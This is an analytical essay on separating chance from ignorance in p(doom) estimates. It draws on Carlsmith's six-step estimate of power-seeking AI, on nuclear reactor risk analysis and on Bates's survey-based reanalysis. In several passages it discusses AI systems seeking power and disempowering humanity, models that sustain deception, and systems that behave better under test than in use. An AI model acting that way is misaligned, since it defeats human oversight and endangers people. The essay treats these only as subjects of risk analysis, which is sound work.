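# Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty in estimates of AI catastrophe

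## The two kinds of uncertainty and what an AI catastrophe estimate contains

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing something, while aleatory uncertainty comes from chance. Tossing a coin of unknown bias involves both. Suppose someone picks one of two trick coins, one that lands heads 80% of the time and one that does so 20% of the time, and can't tell which it is. The chosen coin's bias is a fixed fact, so uncertainty about it is epistemic. Uncertainty about how the next toss will land, given the bias, is aleatory.

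A few tosses quickly reduce the ignorance about which coin this is. Eight heads in ten tosses would move the odds that it is the heads-heavy coin from even to about 4,000 to 1. The eleventh toss would still have about a one in five chance of coming up tails, and more tosses would not lower that chance.

People who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe usually give a single number that covers both epistemic and aleatory uncertainty. One person may say 20% because they think the outcome depends on facts about AI training that are already true but not yet discovered. Another may say 20% because they think events could go either way, however much anyone learned beforehand. Most people probably mean some mixture of the two.

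### What the terms mean

Reactor safety analysts have long distinguished the two kinds of uncertainty. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, ties aleatory uncertainty to the random nature of events such as component failures. Epistemic uncertainty covers gaps in what analysts know about how to represent the plant, and the guidance divides it into three types. Parameter uncertainty concerns the value of a number in the model, such as the coin's bias. Model uncertainty concerns the form of the model. For example, the tosses may not be independent, because the person tossing has learned to influence the result. Completeness uncertainty concerns whatever the model leaves out, such as the possibility that the coin rolls away and is lost.

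Aleatory uncertainty in this sense always belongs to a model. It is the variability among events that would remain if one knew all the model's parameters. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, make the dependence on the modeller explicit: they call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not, which critics of the split take as a sign that it marks no real difference in the world. (Writers on machine learning often say "aleatoric"; the meaning is the same.)

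In practice the two kinds of uncertainty are mixed, as Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*. An engineer designing a building treats the wind as random, but estimates the statistics of that randomness from a limited historical record. Li and colleagues conclude that even the model of the random part contains epistemic uncertainty, which shrinks as the record grows. The same is true of the coin, because a person has to find out that it lands heads 80% of the time.

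A credence is a person's degree of belief in a statement, expressed as a probability. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024), the statistician David Spiegelhalter describes flipping a coin, peeking at it and covering it up. He finds that most people still say 50–50, with some reluctance, although no randomness is left. A credence describes what a person knows, so people can hold one about any fact they don't know, even if it was settled years ago.

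### What p(doom) refers to

"P(doom)" is the informal name for a person's credence that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, whether through extinction or in some other way. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) notes that people who ask for the number seldom specify how much destruction would count. He also cites a study in which sceptics put the probability at 0.001 and concerned participants put it at 0.25, and he suspects that imprecise terms account for part of such disagreements. A usable p(doom) must therefore specify an outcome, a date and any conditions (for instance, "if nobody regulates AI development").

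The best-known itemised estimate is *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith published while working at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It breaks one route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps. The route involves AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would let them do. Each probability below is conditional on the earlier steps having come true.

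| Step | Claim | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2 | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3 | It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, yet still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4 | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
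| 5 | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6 | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith's reasons show that the steps are very different. His 40% on step 3 reflects technical doubt about how hard it will be to build capable systems that don't seek power, and how often a dangerous system could pass for a safe one. His 40% on step 5 reflects doubt about how a political and military struggle would go. Misaligned systems have by then done damage on the scale of several major hurricanes, and he thinks the world might still respond effectively, though he wouldn't count on it. Step 3 may mostly reflect ignorance and step 5 may involve a good deal of luck, but nothing in the table confirms that.

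Carlsmith gives several warnings about the arithmetic. People struggle to fully imagine that the earlier steps have come true, so they may treat the steps as less correlated than they are. They may also avoid assigning very high probabilities, in which case every extra step lowers the product. And catastrophe could arrive without all six steps, for example if somebody built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity when the commercial incentives were weak. He would add perhaps a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that do not fit the premises, though he calls the size of this adjustment "especially unprincipled". Reactor engineers would call it a correction for completeness uncertainty.

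In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. The note gives no new figures for the six steps, so it doesn't show which of them he had changed his mind about. In late 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gave a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" to the technology that Anthropic and similar companies are building ending humanity's future. That statement has no date and does not restrict the cause to the six-step route, so it would be a mistake to plot 5%, 10% and "double-digit" on one line as estimates of the same quantity.

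### How the variance divides

A little algebra makes the division exact. Let Y equal 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not. Let t be an unknown parameter, such as the bias of the coin or alignment difficulty (how hard it is to make a highly capable AI system reliably pursue what its developers intend). For each value of t, the chance of catastrophe is p(t). Someone who is unsure of t has credences over its possible values, which give a probability distribution over the possible chances. Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2023) call this a second-order distribution in *Second-Order Uncertainty Quantification*. They developed their measures for programs that classify images and other data, but the mathematics holds for any yes-or-no event.

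The overall probability is the average of the possible chances, weighted by credence:

m = E[p(t)]

For the coin from the drawer this is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as for a fair coin.

The variance of a yes-or-no outcome depends only on its overall probability, and equals m(1 − m). It splits into two terms:

Var(Y) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The term E[p(1 − p)] is the aleatory part, the variance that would remain if one knew t, averaged over the possible values of t. The term Var(p) is the epistemic part, the spread of the possible chances around their mean. The identity holds because E[p(1 − p)] = m − E[p²] and Var(p) = E[p²] − m², which add up to m − m², or m(1 − m).

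Dividing the epistemic part by the total gives the epistemic share:

epistemic share = Var(p) / (m(1 − m))

For the drawer coin, the total variance is 0.25. The aleatory part is 0.16, because both coins have p(1 − p) = 0.8 × 0.2. The epistemic part is 0.3² = 0.09, so the epistemic share is 36%. A coin known to be fair has the same overall probability and total variance, but its epistemic share is zero.

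These quantities also have a more practical reading in terms of forecasting penalties. If a forecaster's penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, a scoring rule that forecasting contests often use, the best forecast without knowing t is m, and the expected penalty is m(1 − m). Learning the true chance beforehand would reduce the expected penalty by Var(p), so the epistemic share is the fraction of the expected penalty that this knowledge would remove. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) builds its measures from expected penalties of this general type.

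### Three analysts who all say 20%

Three hypothetical analysts agree on the outcome, the date and the conditions, and each puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 20%.

Analyst A is sure that the chance of catastrophe is 0.20. A thinks the relevant facts are known well enough and the remaining uncertainty is about how chance events will turn out. Analyst B thinks the outcome is already decided, because the methods developers will use are either bound to fail or bound to work. B gives a credence of 0.20 to the first possibility. Analyst C has both kinds of uncertainty. C gives a credence of 0.25 to a world in which alignment is hard and the chance of catastrophe is 0.65, and 0.75 to a world in which alignment is easier and the chance is 0.05.

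| Analyst | Possible chances (credence in each) | Mean | Aleatory part | Epistemic part | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 (1.00) | 20% | 0.16 | 0 | 0% |
| B | 1 (0.20) or 0 (0.80) | 20% | 0 | 0.16 | 100% |
| C | 0.65 (0.25) or 0.05 (0.75) | 20% | 0.0925 | 0.0675 | 42% |

The figure for C takes four steps.

1. The mean is 0.25 × 0.65 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.1625 + 0.0375 = 0.20.
2. The hard world lies 0.45 above the mean and the easier world 0.15 below it. Their squares are 0.2025 and 0.0225.
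3. Weighting the squares by credence gives Var(p) = 0.25 × 0.2025 + 0.75 × 0.0225 = 0.0675.
4. The total variance is 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16, and 0.0675 / 0.16 is 0.42.

Any reasonable measure will rate Analyst A's uncertainty as 0% epistemic and Analyst B's as 100%. Sale and colleagues require of any sensible measure that epistemic uncertainty be zero exactly when a person is certain of the chance, as A is. They also require that aleatory uncertainty be zero when every possibility a person considers is a guaranteed outcome, as it is for B.

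C's 42% is less solid because it depends on using variance as the measure. Machine-learning researchers more often use Shannon entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable an outcome is. With entropy, the same calculation gives C a share of about 38%. Sale and colleagues prefer variance because entropy lacks some of the properties they think a measure should have. C is somewhat nearer to A than to B with either measure, but the second digit of its share is unreliable.

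Lohn holds that uncertainty about existential risk from AI is mostly ignorance, since there is no history of repeated events to draw on. One of his examples is evidence that models which behave deceptively keep up the deception 85% of the time. Even with that chance measured, experts may not know when a model would begin to deceive or how society would respond. The example is fair, but his conclusion is a judgement about the state of the evidence, and he does not calculate what share of the uncertainty comes from ignorance.

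The epistemic share can be lower than one would guess. Suppose step 3 of Carlsmith's six steps is a technical fact that is already true or false, while the other five are pure chance with the probabilities he gave. The chance of catastrophe is then 12.8% if step 3 is true, which has a credence of 0.40, and zero if it is false. The mean is still 5.1%, but the epistemic share is only about 8%. When an outcome is improbable even in the worse case, most of the expected error remains after one learns which case is true. Step 3 is still important, because learning that it was true would multiply the estimate by two and a half. If all six steps were settled facts, the epistemic share would be 100%. Carlsmith's published total is compatible with both readings and with everything between them.

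So an estimate has to give a share as well as the possible chances, and readers can't work out either from the single number that people usually publish. If A, B and C publish only their 20%, their different views look identical. Each would regard odds of four to one against catastrophe as fair for a single bet, and the usual scoring rules would give all three the same score whatever happened.

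## The engineers' case for keeping chance and ignorance apart

In the 1970s, reactor safety engineers had the same trouble with single numbers that Analysts A, B and C have. They had begun to publish estimates of how often a nuclear plant would have a serious accident, and critics wanted to know how much confidence the estimates deserved. A single number combines how often an event would happen with how well anyone knows that frequency, and the engineers came to state the two separately.

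### Frequency and probability

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) defines risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Analysts answer by listing scenarios, each with a likelihood and a measure of damage. The complete list is the risk, and it ends with a category for scenarios nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick reject the common formula of probability times consequence because it can give the same score to a rare disaster and a frequent small loss.

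An estimate of existential catastrophe fixes the consequence in advance, so only the likelihood remains to be estimated. Kaplan and Garrick found that people were using one word for two ideas of likelihood. They reserve "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, such as the number of times per year that the turbine at a certain plant shuts itself down. A frequency describes the plant, and in principle someone could measure it. "Probability" is their word for a credence, which describes what the analyst knows about the plant.

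They call a second-order distribution over the possible frequencies a "probability of frequency". With the trick coin, someone predicting the share of heads in 10,000 tosses would assign a probability of 0.5 to a share close to 80% and 0.5 to a share close to 20%. Averaging the two frequencies gives the 0.5 probability of heads on the next toss, but nobody could work out the 80% and the 20% from that 0.5 alone.

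In the turbine example, engineers start from general knowledge of the design and the record of similar plants, which leave a wide spread of possible frequencies. They then use Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, to narrow the spread as the plant accumulates years of operation, much as a few tosses narrow it for the coin.

This scheme suits events that recur. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) allows a plain probability, without a frequency, for a single event such as a mission to Mars. But he considers the probability of frequency the most useful format, and he extends it to any event that one can imagine repeating. If humanity developed advanced AI a thousand times, with the unknown technical facts the same each time, A would expect about 200 catastrophes, B would expect either 1,000 or none, and C would expect about 650 or about 50.

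These figures depend on what is held fixed from one repetition to the next. The choice is easy for a turbine, because the repetitions are years of running the same plant. It is less obvious for AI, so readers can't interpret an estimate unless they know what the analyst chose to hold fixed.

### The regulator's guidance

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes the same separation in its current guidance. Drouin and colleagues describe a probabilistic risk assessment as a model of chance events, such as pumps failing and valves sticking, with a rate for each. Parameter, model and completeness uncertainty are doubts about whether that model is right, and analysts handle each differently.

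Engineers put a probability distribution on every uncertain parameter, such as the failure rate of a type of pump. When they are unsure what form the model should take, they usually rerun the calculation under other assumptions. For example, experts disagree about how the seals on a reactor's coolant pumps behave after a loss of cooling, so engineers try more than one model of the seals and check whether the result changes.

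Completeness is harder to deal with. If analysts know that something is missing, such as a model of earthquakes, they can calculate an upper limit on what it might add to the risk. For gaps that nobody has noticed, Drouin and colleagues rely on other protections, such as safety margins. Kaplan and Garrick would go further and assign a probability to the category of scenarios nobody has thought of, using as evidence that none has happened yet.

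So the distribution a reactor study produces may cover little more than uncertainty about the parameters. Drouin and colleagues also concede that the border between parameter and model uncertainty isn't sharp, since changing a parameter can amount to a small change in the model's form. Analyst C represents alignment difficulty as one unknown with two possible values, which treats it as a parameter when it may be a gap in everyone's model.

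Engineers combine the uncertain parameters by running a simulation. A computer draws a value for each parameter from its distribution, calculates how often accidents would happen if those values were correct, and repeats the process thousands of times. Each pass gives one possible accident frequency, which already accounts for chance, and the spread of frequencies across passes represents the analysts' ignorance.

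A plant may have a dozen pumps of one type, and engineers estimate the failure rate of each pump from the same pooled record. If the true rate is higher than they think, it is higher for all twelve, so the computer must draw the rate once per pass and use it for every pump. Engineers call this dependence between the estimates the state-of-knowledge correlation. It can connect components that have no physical link, unlike common-cause failure, in which one event such as a flood disables several components together.

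### Two valves in parallel

Drouin and colleagues use a system of two valves to show what happens when analysts ignore this correlation. The valves are in parallel, so the system fails only if both fail to open. Both are the same type, and X is the unknown probability that a valve of this type fails to open. The mean of X, written E(X), is 0.0015.

If the analyst knew X, the chance that both valves fail would be X × X, or X². Without knowing X, the analyst needs the average of X² over all its possible values, E(X²). It is tempting to average X first and then square the result, which gives E(X)². That would be correct if each valve had its own unknown probability and learning about one told the analyst nothing about the other. With a single X for both valves it is too low, because the definition of variance gives

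E(X²) = E(X)² + Var(X)

and the variance is above zero whenever X is uncertain. The high values of X do the damage. If X is ten times higher, the two valves are a hundred times more likely to fail together.

In the example, E(X²) is 6.0 in a million, while E(X)² is only about 2.3 in a million.

| Quantity | One X for both valves | A separate X for each valve | Understated by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
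| Mean chance that both valves fail | 6.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 |
| Variance of that chance | 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 50.6 |

The variance in the bottom row measures how unsure the analyst is about the system's chance of failure. It equals E(X⁴) − E(X²)² when both valves share one X, and E(X²)² − E(X)⁴ when each has its own. An analyst who ignores the shared parameter would therefore publish a mean that is too low and be far too confident in it.

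The error grows with the analyst's uncertainty about X. The correct mean divided by the wrong one is 1 + Var(X)/E(X)². In the valve example, the standard deviation of X is larger than its mean, so the ratio reaches 2.7. If the standard deviation were a tenth of the mean, the error would be 1%. The error can also remove risks from the model. Reactor models contain so many combinations of failures that analysts drop those below a probability cutoff, and a combination with an understated probability may be dropped before anyone examines it.

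The three analysts' figures give the same result on a larger scale. Suppose their 20% referred to the failure of one safeguard on an AI system, and developers added a second safeguard of the same type, so that harm follows only if both fail. Suppose also that the safeguards share only the unknown chance of failure. A multiplies 0.20 by 0.20 and gets 4%. B's answer stays at 20%, because either both safeguards work or neither does, so the second adds no protection. C gets 0.25 × 0.65² + 0.75 × 0.05², which is 10.75%, or about 2.7 times A's answer.

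The valve calculation is the strongest part of the engineers' case. It shows that analysts need to separate chance from ignorance to get the best single number right, as well as to show how confident they are. But it doesn't prove that chance and ignorance differ in kind. It requires analysts to keep track of which unknowns the components share, and people who regard all uncertainty as ignorance can do that too.

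### Could a steam explosion breach the containment?

Engineers have failure records for valves, but they had none from which to judge whether a steam explosion in a melted reactor core could break open the containment, the strong outer building that keeps radioactive material in. That question looks more like alignment difficulty than valve failure does. Physics fixes the answer for a given reactor, but for decades nobody knew it.

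In the sequence that worried them, the core loses its cooling water and melts. Some of the fuel refreezes into a crust that holds up the molten fuel. When the crust breaks, tonnes of molten fuel fall into the water left at the bottom of the reactor vessel. Within milliseconds the heat turns water to steam, which hurls fuel and water upwards. The top of the vessel breaks off and pierces the containment. Engineers call this an alpha-mode failure.

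A rough energy budget can't rule it out. The NRC's *Issues Important to Quantification of Risk*, an appendix to its 1990 study of five reactors, puts the heat in the fuel at around 100,000 megajoules. Breaking the vessel takes around 1,000 megajoules, and so does breaking the containment.

The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 gave the first quantitative estimate. It put the median probability that a core melt would lead to such a breach at 1 in 100, with a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 (the 5th and 95th percentiles). Later reviewers disagreed about whether that range was too wide, according to a new Sandia National Laboratories study that Speis (1984) passed on in *Board Notification*, a memo asking colleagues to alert the NRC's licensing boards. German analysts kept the same median in 1979, and British reviewers saw no reason in 1982 to narrow the range. A Swedish government committee thought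 it possible to exclude a breach completely. Theofanous and Saito, at Purdue University, put the probability at least a hundred times below the 1975 median.

The Sandia team, Berman, Swenson and Wickett, tried to find out what was physically possible. They listed the poorly known quantities, such as the width of the stream of falling fuel and the share of its heat that would turn into motion, and gave each a range. They then ran three sets of simulations, one with every quantity drawn from the bottom third of its range, one from the middle third and one from the top third. At most 7 tonnes of fuel could mix with the water in the bottom third, and between 56 and 94 tonnes could in the top third. The probability of a breach came out at 0 for the bottom third, about 1 in 10,000 for the middle and nearly 1 for the top.

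The team warned readers not to take the middle figure as a best estimate. Drawing every quantity from the top third at once is also an extreme assumption, so the result shows the limits of what was possible but not how likely each possibility was. Researchers who gave low figures often argued that steam would drive the fuel and water apart before much of them could mix. Berman and his colleagues considered that possible but unproven.

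Thirteen experts reviewed the question for the NRC in 1984 and 1985. For its 1990 study, the NRC combined their views with Berman's. Most of them divided the sequence into stages and multiplied the probabilities, much as Carlsmith does for AI. Those who gave separate figures for the stages differed widely.

| Stage, given the stages before it | Experts' probabilities |
|---|---|
| A large mass of molten fuel falls into the water together | Low for some experts, 0.75 to 1 for others |
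| Fuel and water mix on a large scale | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| Something sets off an explosion, at low pressure | 1 |
| The top of the vessel breaks off with enough energy to pierce the containment | Mostly 0.01 to 1 |

Multiplying probabilities like this is safe only if every stage is necessary. *Evaluation of the bases for estimating alpha-mode failure probabilities* reports that most analyses assumed this. Some of the NRC's experts doubted it, pointing out that a small explosion might disturb the fuel and create the conditions for a larger one, even if little mixing had occurred beforehand. Carlsmith gives a similar warning about his six steps.

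The NRC obtained eleven independent sets of probabilities, with a pooled median of about 4 in 100,000. Two experts gave zero, and the others' medians ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 100. Kaplan and Garrick claim that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same probabilities. These experts had much the same experiments to go on, but their nonzero medians differed by a factor of about 1,000.

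The pooled median also does not show how much the pooled average depends on the most worried expert. At least half of that expert's distribution lies at or above roughly 1 in 100. With eleven experts weighted equally, this alone adds at least 0.5 × 0.01 / 11, or about 4.5 in 10,000, to the average. The average is therefore at least ten times the median, and it would fall sharply if that expert substantially lowered their estimate.

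Experiments lowered the estimates for some stages and raised them for others. Tests showed that high pressure makes an explosion harder to set off, so the NRC set the probability for high-pressure accidents at a tenth of the low-pressure figure. Other tests undermined Squarer and Leverett's estimate of 1 in 10,000, which they had reached by multiplying three factors. One factor was a 1 in 10 chance that the water would be below its boiling point, which Squarer thought was necessary for an explosion. But researchers had seen two explosions in water at its boiling point and three in water only 2 to 5 degrees below it. Without that factor, and with the others unchanged, the product rises to 1 in 1,000.

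Experts also disagreed about whether the tests applied to a reactor. Experimenters typically used less than 40 pounds of molten material, while a reactor could contain up to 280,000 pounds of molten fuel. Theofanous, Najafi and Rumble (1987), in *An Assessment of Steam-Explosion-Induced Containment Failure*, tried to consolidate the earlier models. A critic replied in *Comments on "An Assessment of Steam-Explosion-Induced Containment Failure. Parts I-IV"* that they had made real advances but had misinterpreted or misrepresented some of their own work.

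Most experts eventually agreed. *A reassessment of the potential for an alpha-mode containment failure* reports on a second workshop of the review group, after which nine of eleven experts considered the issue resolved from a risk perspective. Brunett, Denning and Aldemir (2014), in *A Reassessment of Low Probability Containment Failure Modes and Phenomena*, concluded that analysts could drop alpha-mode failure from further consideration. Between 1975 and 2014, people learned more about core melts while the physics stayed the same, as one would expect if most of the original uncertainty was epistemic.

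Some of the uncertainty came from chance rather than ignorance. Berman and his colleagues admitted they didn't know whether each physical quantity would take the same value if the same accident happened twice. The NRC thought small differences in conditions could decide whether an explosion occurred, so only some fraction of core melts would end in a breach. It therefore read each expert's figures as estimates of an unknown frequency.

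Engineers call uncertainties of this sort, about the physical processes that follow a core melt, "phenomenological". Kaplan (1993), in *Formalisms for Handling Phenomenological Uncertainties*, drew on work by Theofanous and colleagues on a related question, whether the steel liner of an early type of containment would fail. He compared their method with those that analysts use for earthquakes and for cracks in reactor components, and argued for using words such as "probability", "frequency" and "variability" consistently.

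An expert who says "1 in 100" might mean that one core melt in every hundred would breach the containment, or that there is a 1 in 100 chance that every core melt would do so. Analysts A and B differ in this way.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The valve calculation also applies to AI, because its arithmetic holds for any unknown that several systems share, but the inputs are much harder to find. Engineers estimate valve failure rates from years of operation, and nobody has an operating record for AI systems capable of disempowering humanity. Failures of weaker systems provide some evidence, though someone has to judge how far it applies to these systems.

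The same lack of a record weakens Kaplan and Garrick's treatment of scenarios that nobody has thought of. Thousands of years of combined reactor operation without a new type of accident would be good evidence that such accidents are rare. Highly capable AI systems have no operating record, so an analyst can infer almost nothing about how rare new types of accident would be.

Nobody had a record of full-scale steam explosions in reactors either, but researchers could run small tests and extrapolate from the results. They knew which quantities to measure, and thermodynamics limited some of them at any scale. For example, at most 40 to 50% of the heat in an explosion can turn into motion. Researchers still argued for years about whether the tests applied to a reactor. AI researchers can test small models, but they know of no small-scale test whose result is sure to hold for far more capable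 systems, and they have no equivalent of the thermodynamic limits. A deceptive AI system, like the one in Lohn's example, might also behave better in a test than in use.

The reactor question also stayed the same while people worked on it. The difficulty of alignment may change whenever developers adopt a new way of training AI, so researchers could work it out for one generation of systems and have to start again with the next.

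## The case for reporting a distribution instead of a single probability

Some writers want AI estimates to look more like a reactor study, with a second-order distribution in place of the single number.

*'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022), an essay by Alex Bates, makes the main case for reporting a distribution. Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker seeking arguments that would change its estimates of AI risk. The Fund put the probability of catastrophe at 15% if somebody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), and gave 3% as an example of an estimate that would make it change direction. Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%, but he cared more about stating the result another way, that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%.

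### From 18.7% to 1.6%

Bates took his method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that the universe seems likely to contain many civilisations and yet we see no sign of any. People usually estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the number of habitable planets in a typical planetary system. Published values for some factors differ by many orders of magnitude. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord picked one published value at random for each factor, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. A few runs give enormous numbers of civilisations, which keeps the average high, but in many others we are alone, so it is not very surprising that we see no sign of anyone else.

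Carlsmith's estimate is also a product of uncertain factors, so Bates applied the same method to it. To adapt the six steps to the Fund's question, he removed the 2070 deadline and the step in which AGI gets built, and added a step to exclude catastrophes that people deliberately cause with AI. Then he surveyed 42 readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk. Fourteen described themselves as at least marginally expert.

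| Step, given the steps before it | All respondents | Self-described experts |
|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI encounters inputs that give it the power to do a lot of damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
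| It permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product | 18.7% | 29.6% |

In each of its 5,000 runs, the simulation took one answer to each of the six questions, usually from different respondents, and multiplied the six answers together. Just over half of the runs gave a risk under 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The ordinary mean of all the runs was 9.65%.

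The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds from the same runs. To calculate it, one converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), averages the logarithms of the odds, and converts the result back to a probability. This average gives very small probabilities much more influence than the ordinary mean does.

Bates explains the low result by pointing out that high and low answers don't cancel in a product. Six answers of 60% multiply to about 5%. If one of them is changed to 10% and another to 100%, the product falls to about 1%. He is right, and this is why so many of the runs fall below the average, but it doesn't lower the average itself.

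Two steps are enough to see why. Suppose the probability of each step is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and the two are independent. The product is then 1%, 9%, 9% or 81%. The median is 9%, but the mean is 25%, which is also what one gets by multiplying 50% by 50% and ignoring the uncertainty. For independent steps this always holds:

E(p₁p₂) = E(p₁) × E(p₂)

A commenter on the essay pointed out that the 9.65% should therefore equal the product of the ordinary averages for the six steps, with no simulation needed. Bates multiplied them and got 9.74%, and he attributed the small difference to missing answers. So the drop from 18.7% to 9.65% comes from changing the type of average, not from the uncertainty. Bates had calculated the step averages in the table as geometric means of odds, and the ordinary averages have a lower product. The rest of the drop, from 9.65% to 1.6%, comes from changing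 the type of average again at the end.

### Which average is the probability?

Analyst C has a credence of 0.25 that the chance of catastrophe is 0.65, and a credence of 0.75 that it is 0.05. With the same beliefs, C could publish any of three headlines.

| Analyst | Mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| B | 20% | Undefined | 0% |
| C | 20% | 11.4% | 5% |

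C's odds are 0.65/0.35, or 1.857, in the hard world and 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526, in the easier one. The geometric mean of these odds, weighted by credence, is 1.857^0.25 × 0.0526^0.75 = 0.128, which is a probability of 11.4%. The median is 5% because C puts three quarters of the credence on the easier world.

Only the mean gives C the right price for a bet. Suppose a contract pays $100 if the catastrophe happens and the holder can still collect. The contract is worth $65 in the hard world and $5 in the easier one. C doesn't know which world this is, so to C the contract is worth 0.25 × $65 + 0.75 × $5, or $20. If C sold it for $11.40, C would expect to lose $8.60.

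One of Bates's critics made the same point with a bet that wins only if two coins both land heads. One coin is fair. The other lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with each equally likely, so the chance of winning is either 1% or 49%. Suppose a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. The mean chance is 25%, which makes the bet worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds gives about 9%, and someone who used that figure would decline the bet.

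The geometric mean of odds is also undefined for B, because the odds of a certain event are infinite and those of an impossible one are zero. Some of Bates's respondents answered 0% or 100%, and he changed those answers to 1% and 99% so he could do the calculation. The same change would make B's headline 6%, but using 0.01% and 99.99% would make it 0.4%. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities would stay between 20% and 21% either way.

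Researchers who pool forecasts from several people, which is the kind of data Bates uses, often find that the geometric mean of odds outperforms the ordinary mean. Jaime Sevilla generally recommends it for that purpose, but he advises using the ordinary mean to combine models whose assumptions exclude one another. That advice applies to Bates's runs, because he describes them as worlds we might be living in, and we can be living in only one of them.

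In the comments, Bates agreed that there was a reasonable argument for the ordinary mean. He still weakly preferred the geometric mean of odds, but he withdrew a footnote in which he had tried to link it to betting, and said that the choice of average mattered less than the distribution. That is a fair defense of reporting the distribution, but it leaves the 1.6% without much support.

The comparison with the Fermi paradox fails at the same point. Bates quotes an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which God flips a coin and makes either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but there is a 50% probability of an empty sky, so the average number of civilisations is a poor guide to whether there are any. An AI estimate averages probabilities instead, so its mean is the probability of catastrophe. The 50% in Alexander's illustration is also a mean of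 probabilities, since an empty sky has a probability of 100% if God makes no civilisations and 0% if he makes ten billion.

### What happens when the answers are shuffled

Each run of the simulation mixed answers from different people, which assumes that a respondent who is pessimistic about one step is no more likely to be pessimistic about the next. A commenter used two invented forecasters to show how this can change the result. Aida gives 10% for each of the six steps, so her overall probability is one in a million. Bjorn gives 99% for each, so his is 94%. Someone who trusts them equally should say 47%. Choosing between their answers at random for each step lowers the mean to 2.6%, because nearly every run combines some of Aida's low numbers with some of Bjorn's high ones and so represents neither forecaster's view.

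Real respondents are less extreme, but the effect is still large. At another commenter's suggestion, Bates multiplied each person's own six answers together. The mean of those products was 17.3%, compared with 9.65% for the shuffled runs, and the geometric mean of odds was 2.3%, compared with 1.6%. Bates thought an error of this size was tolerable when people are unsure of the risk by a factor of ten or more. But 17.3% is slightly above the Future Fund's own figure of 15%, while 9.65% is well below it.

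The correlation between a person's answers could be a fault if it only reflects a gloomy or cheerful temperament, but it could also reflect something real. If alignment is hard, developers are more likely to deploy misaligned systems, and those systems may also be harder to stop once they start seeking power. Independent sampling leaves out shared causes like this, as it did in the valve example. In the two-step example above, a shared cause would make both probabilities 10% or both 90%, raising the mean from 25% to 41%. Bates listed correlated parameters among the main weaknesses of his method.

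The 1.6% also depends heavily on a few extreme answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean of odds rose to about 7%.

### Disagreement and doubt

Bates's survey asked for a single probability at each step rather than a distribution, because he planned to generate the distributions from the spread of answers. Some respondents complained that this kept them from expressing what they thought. The spread measures how much 42 people disagree, which can be very different from how unsure any of them is.

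If all 42 had been copies of Analyst B, each would have said 20% and the simulation would have shown no spread, even though B has no idea which world this is. People like Analyst A, each certain of a different chance, would have produced a wide spread. Telling these cases apart in a survey requires asking each person which chances they consider possible and how much credence they give to each.

This affects the statement Bates preferred to his headline, that we probably live in a world where the risk is under 3%, because its meaning depends on which facts make up a "world". If they include everything that settles the outcome, as B believes they do, the risk in each world is either 0% or 100%. B can then say "we probably live in a world where the risk is zero" while still giving the catastrophe a 20% probability. C can say that we probably live in a world where the risk is 5%. A can't make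 a similar statement, even though all three would accept the same bets.

Even if the statement were true of some well-defined set of worlds, it would only loosely limit the overall risk. In Bates's runs, 51% of the worlds have a risk under 3%. The other 49% could have any risk up to 100%, so the overall probability could be as high as about 50%. Bates recognises part of this when he says that a pessimist could read his results the other way, because if we learn that we are not in a low-risk world, we also learn that the risk is much higher than we thought.

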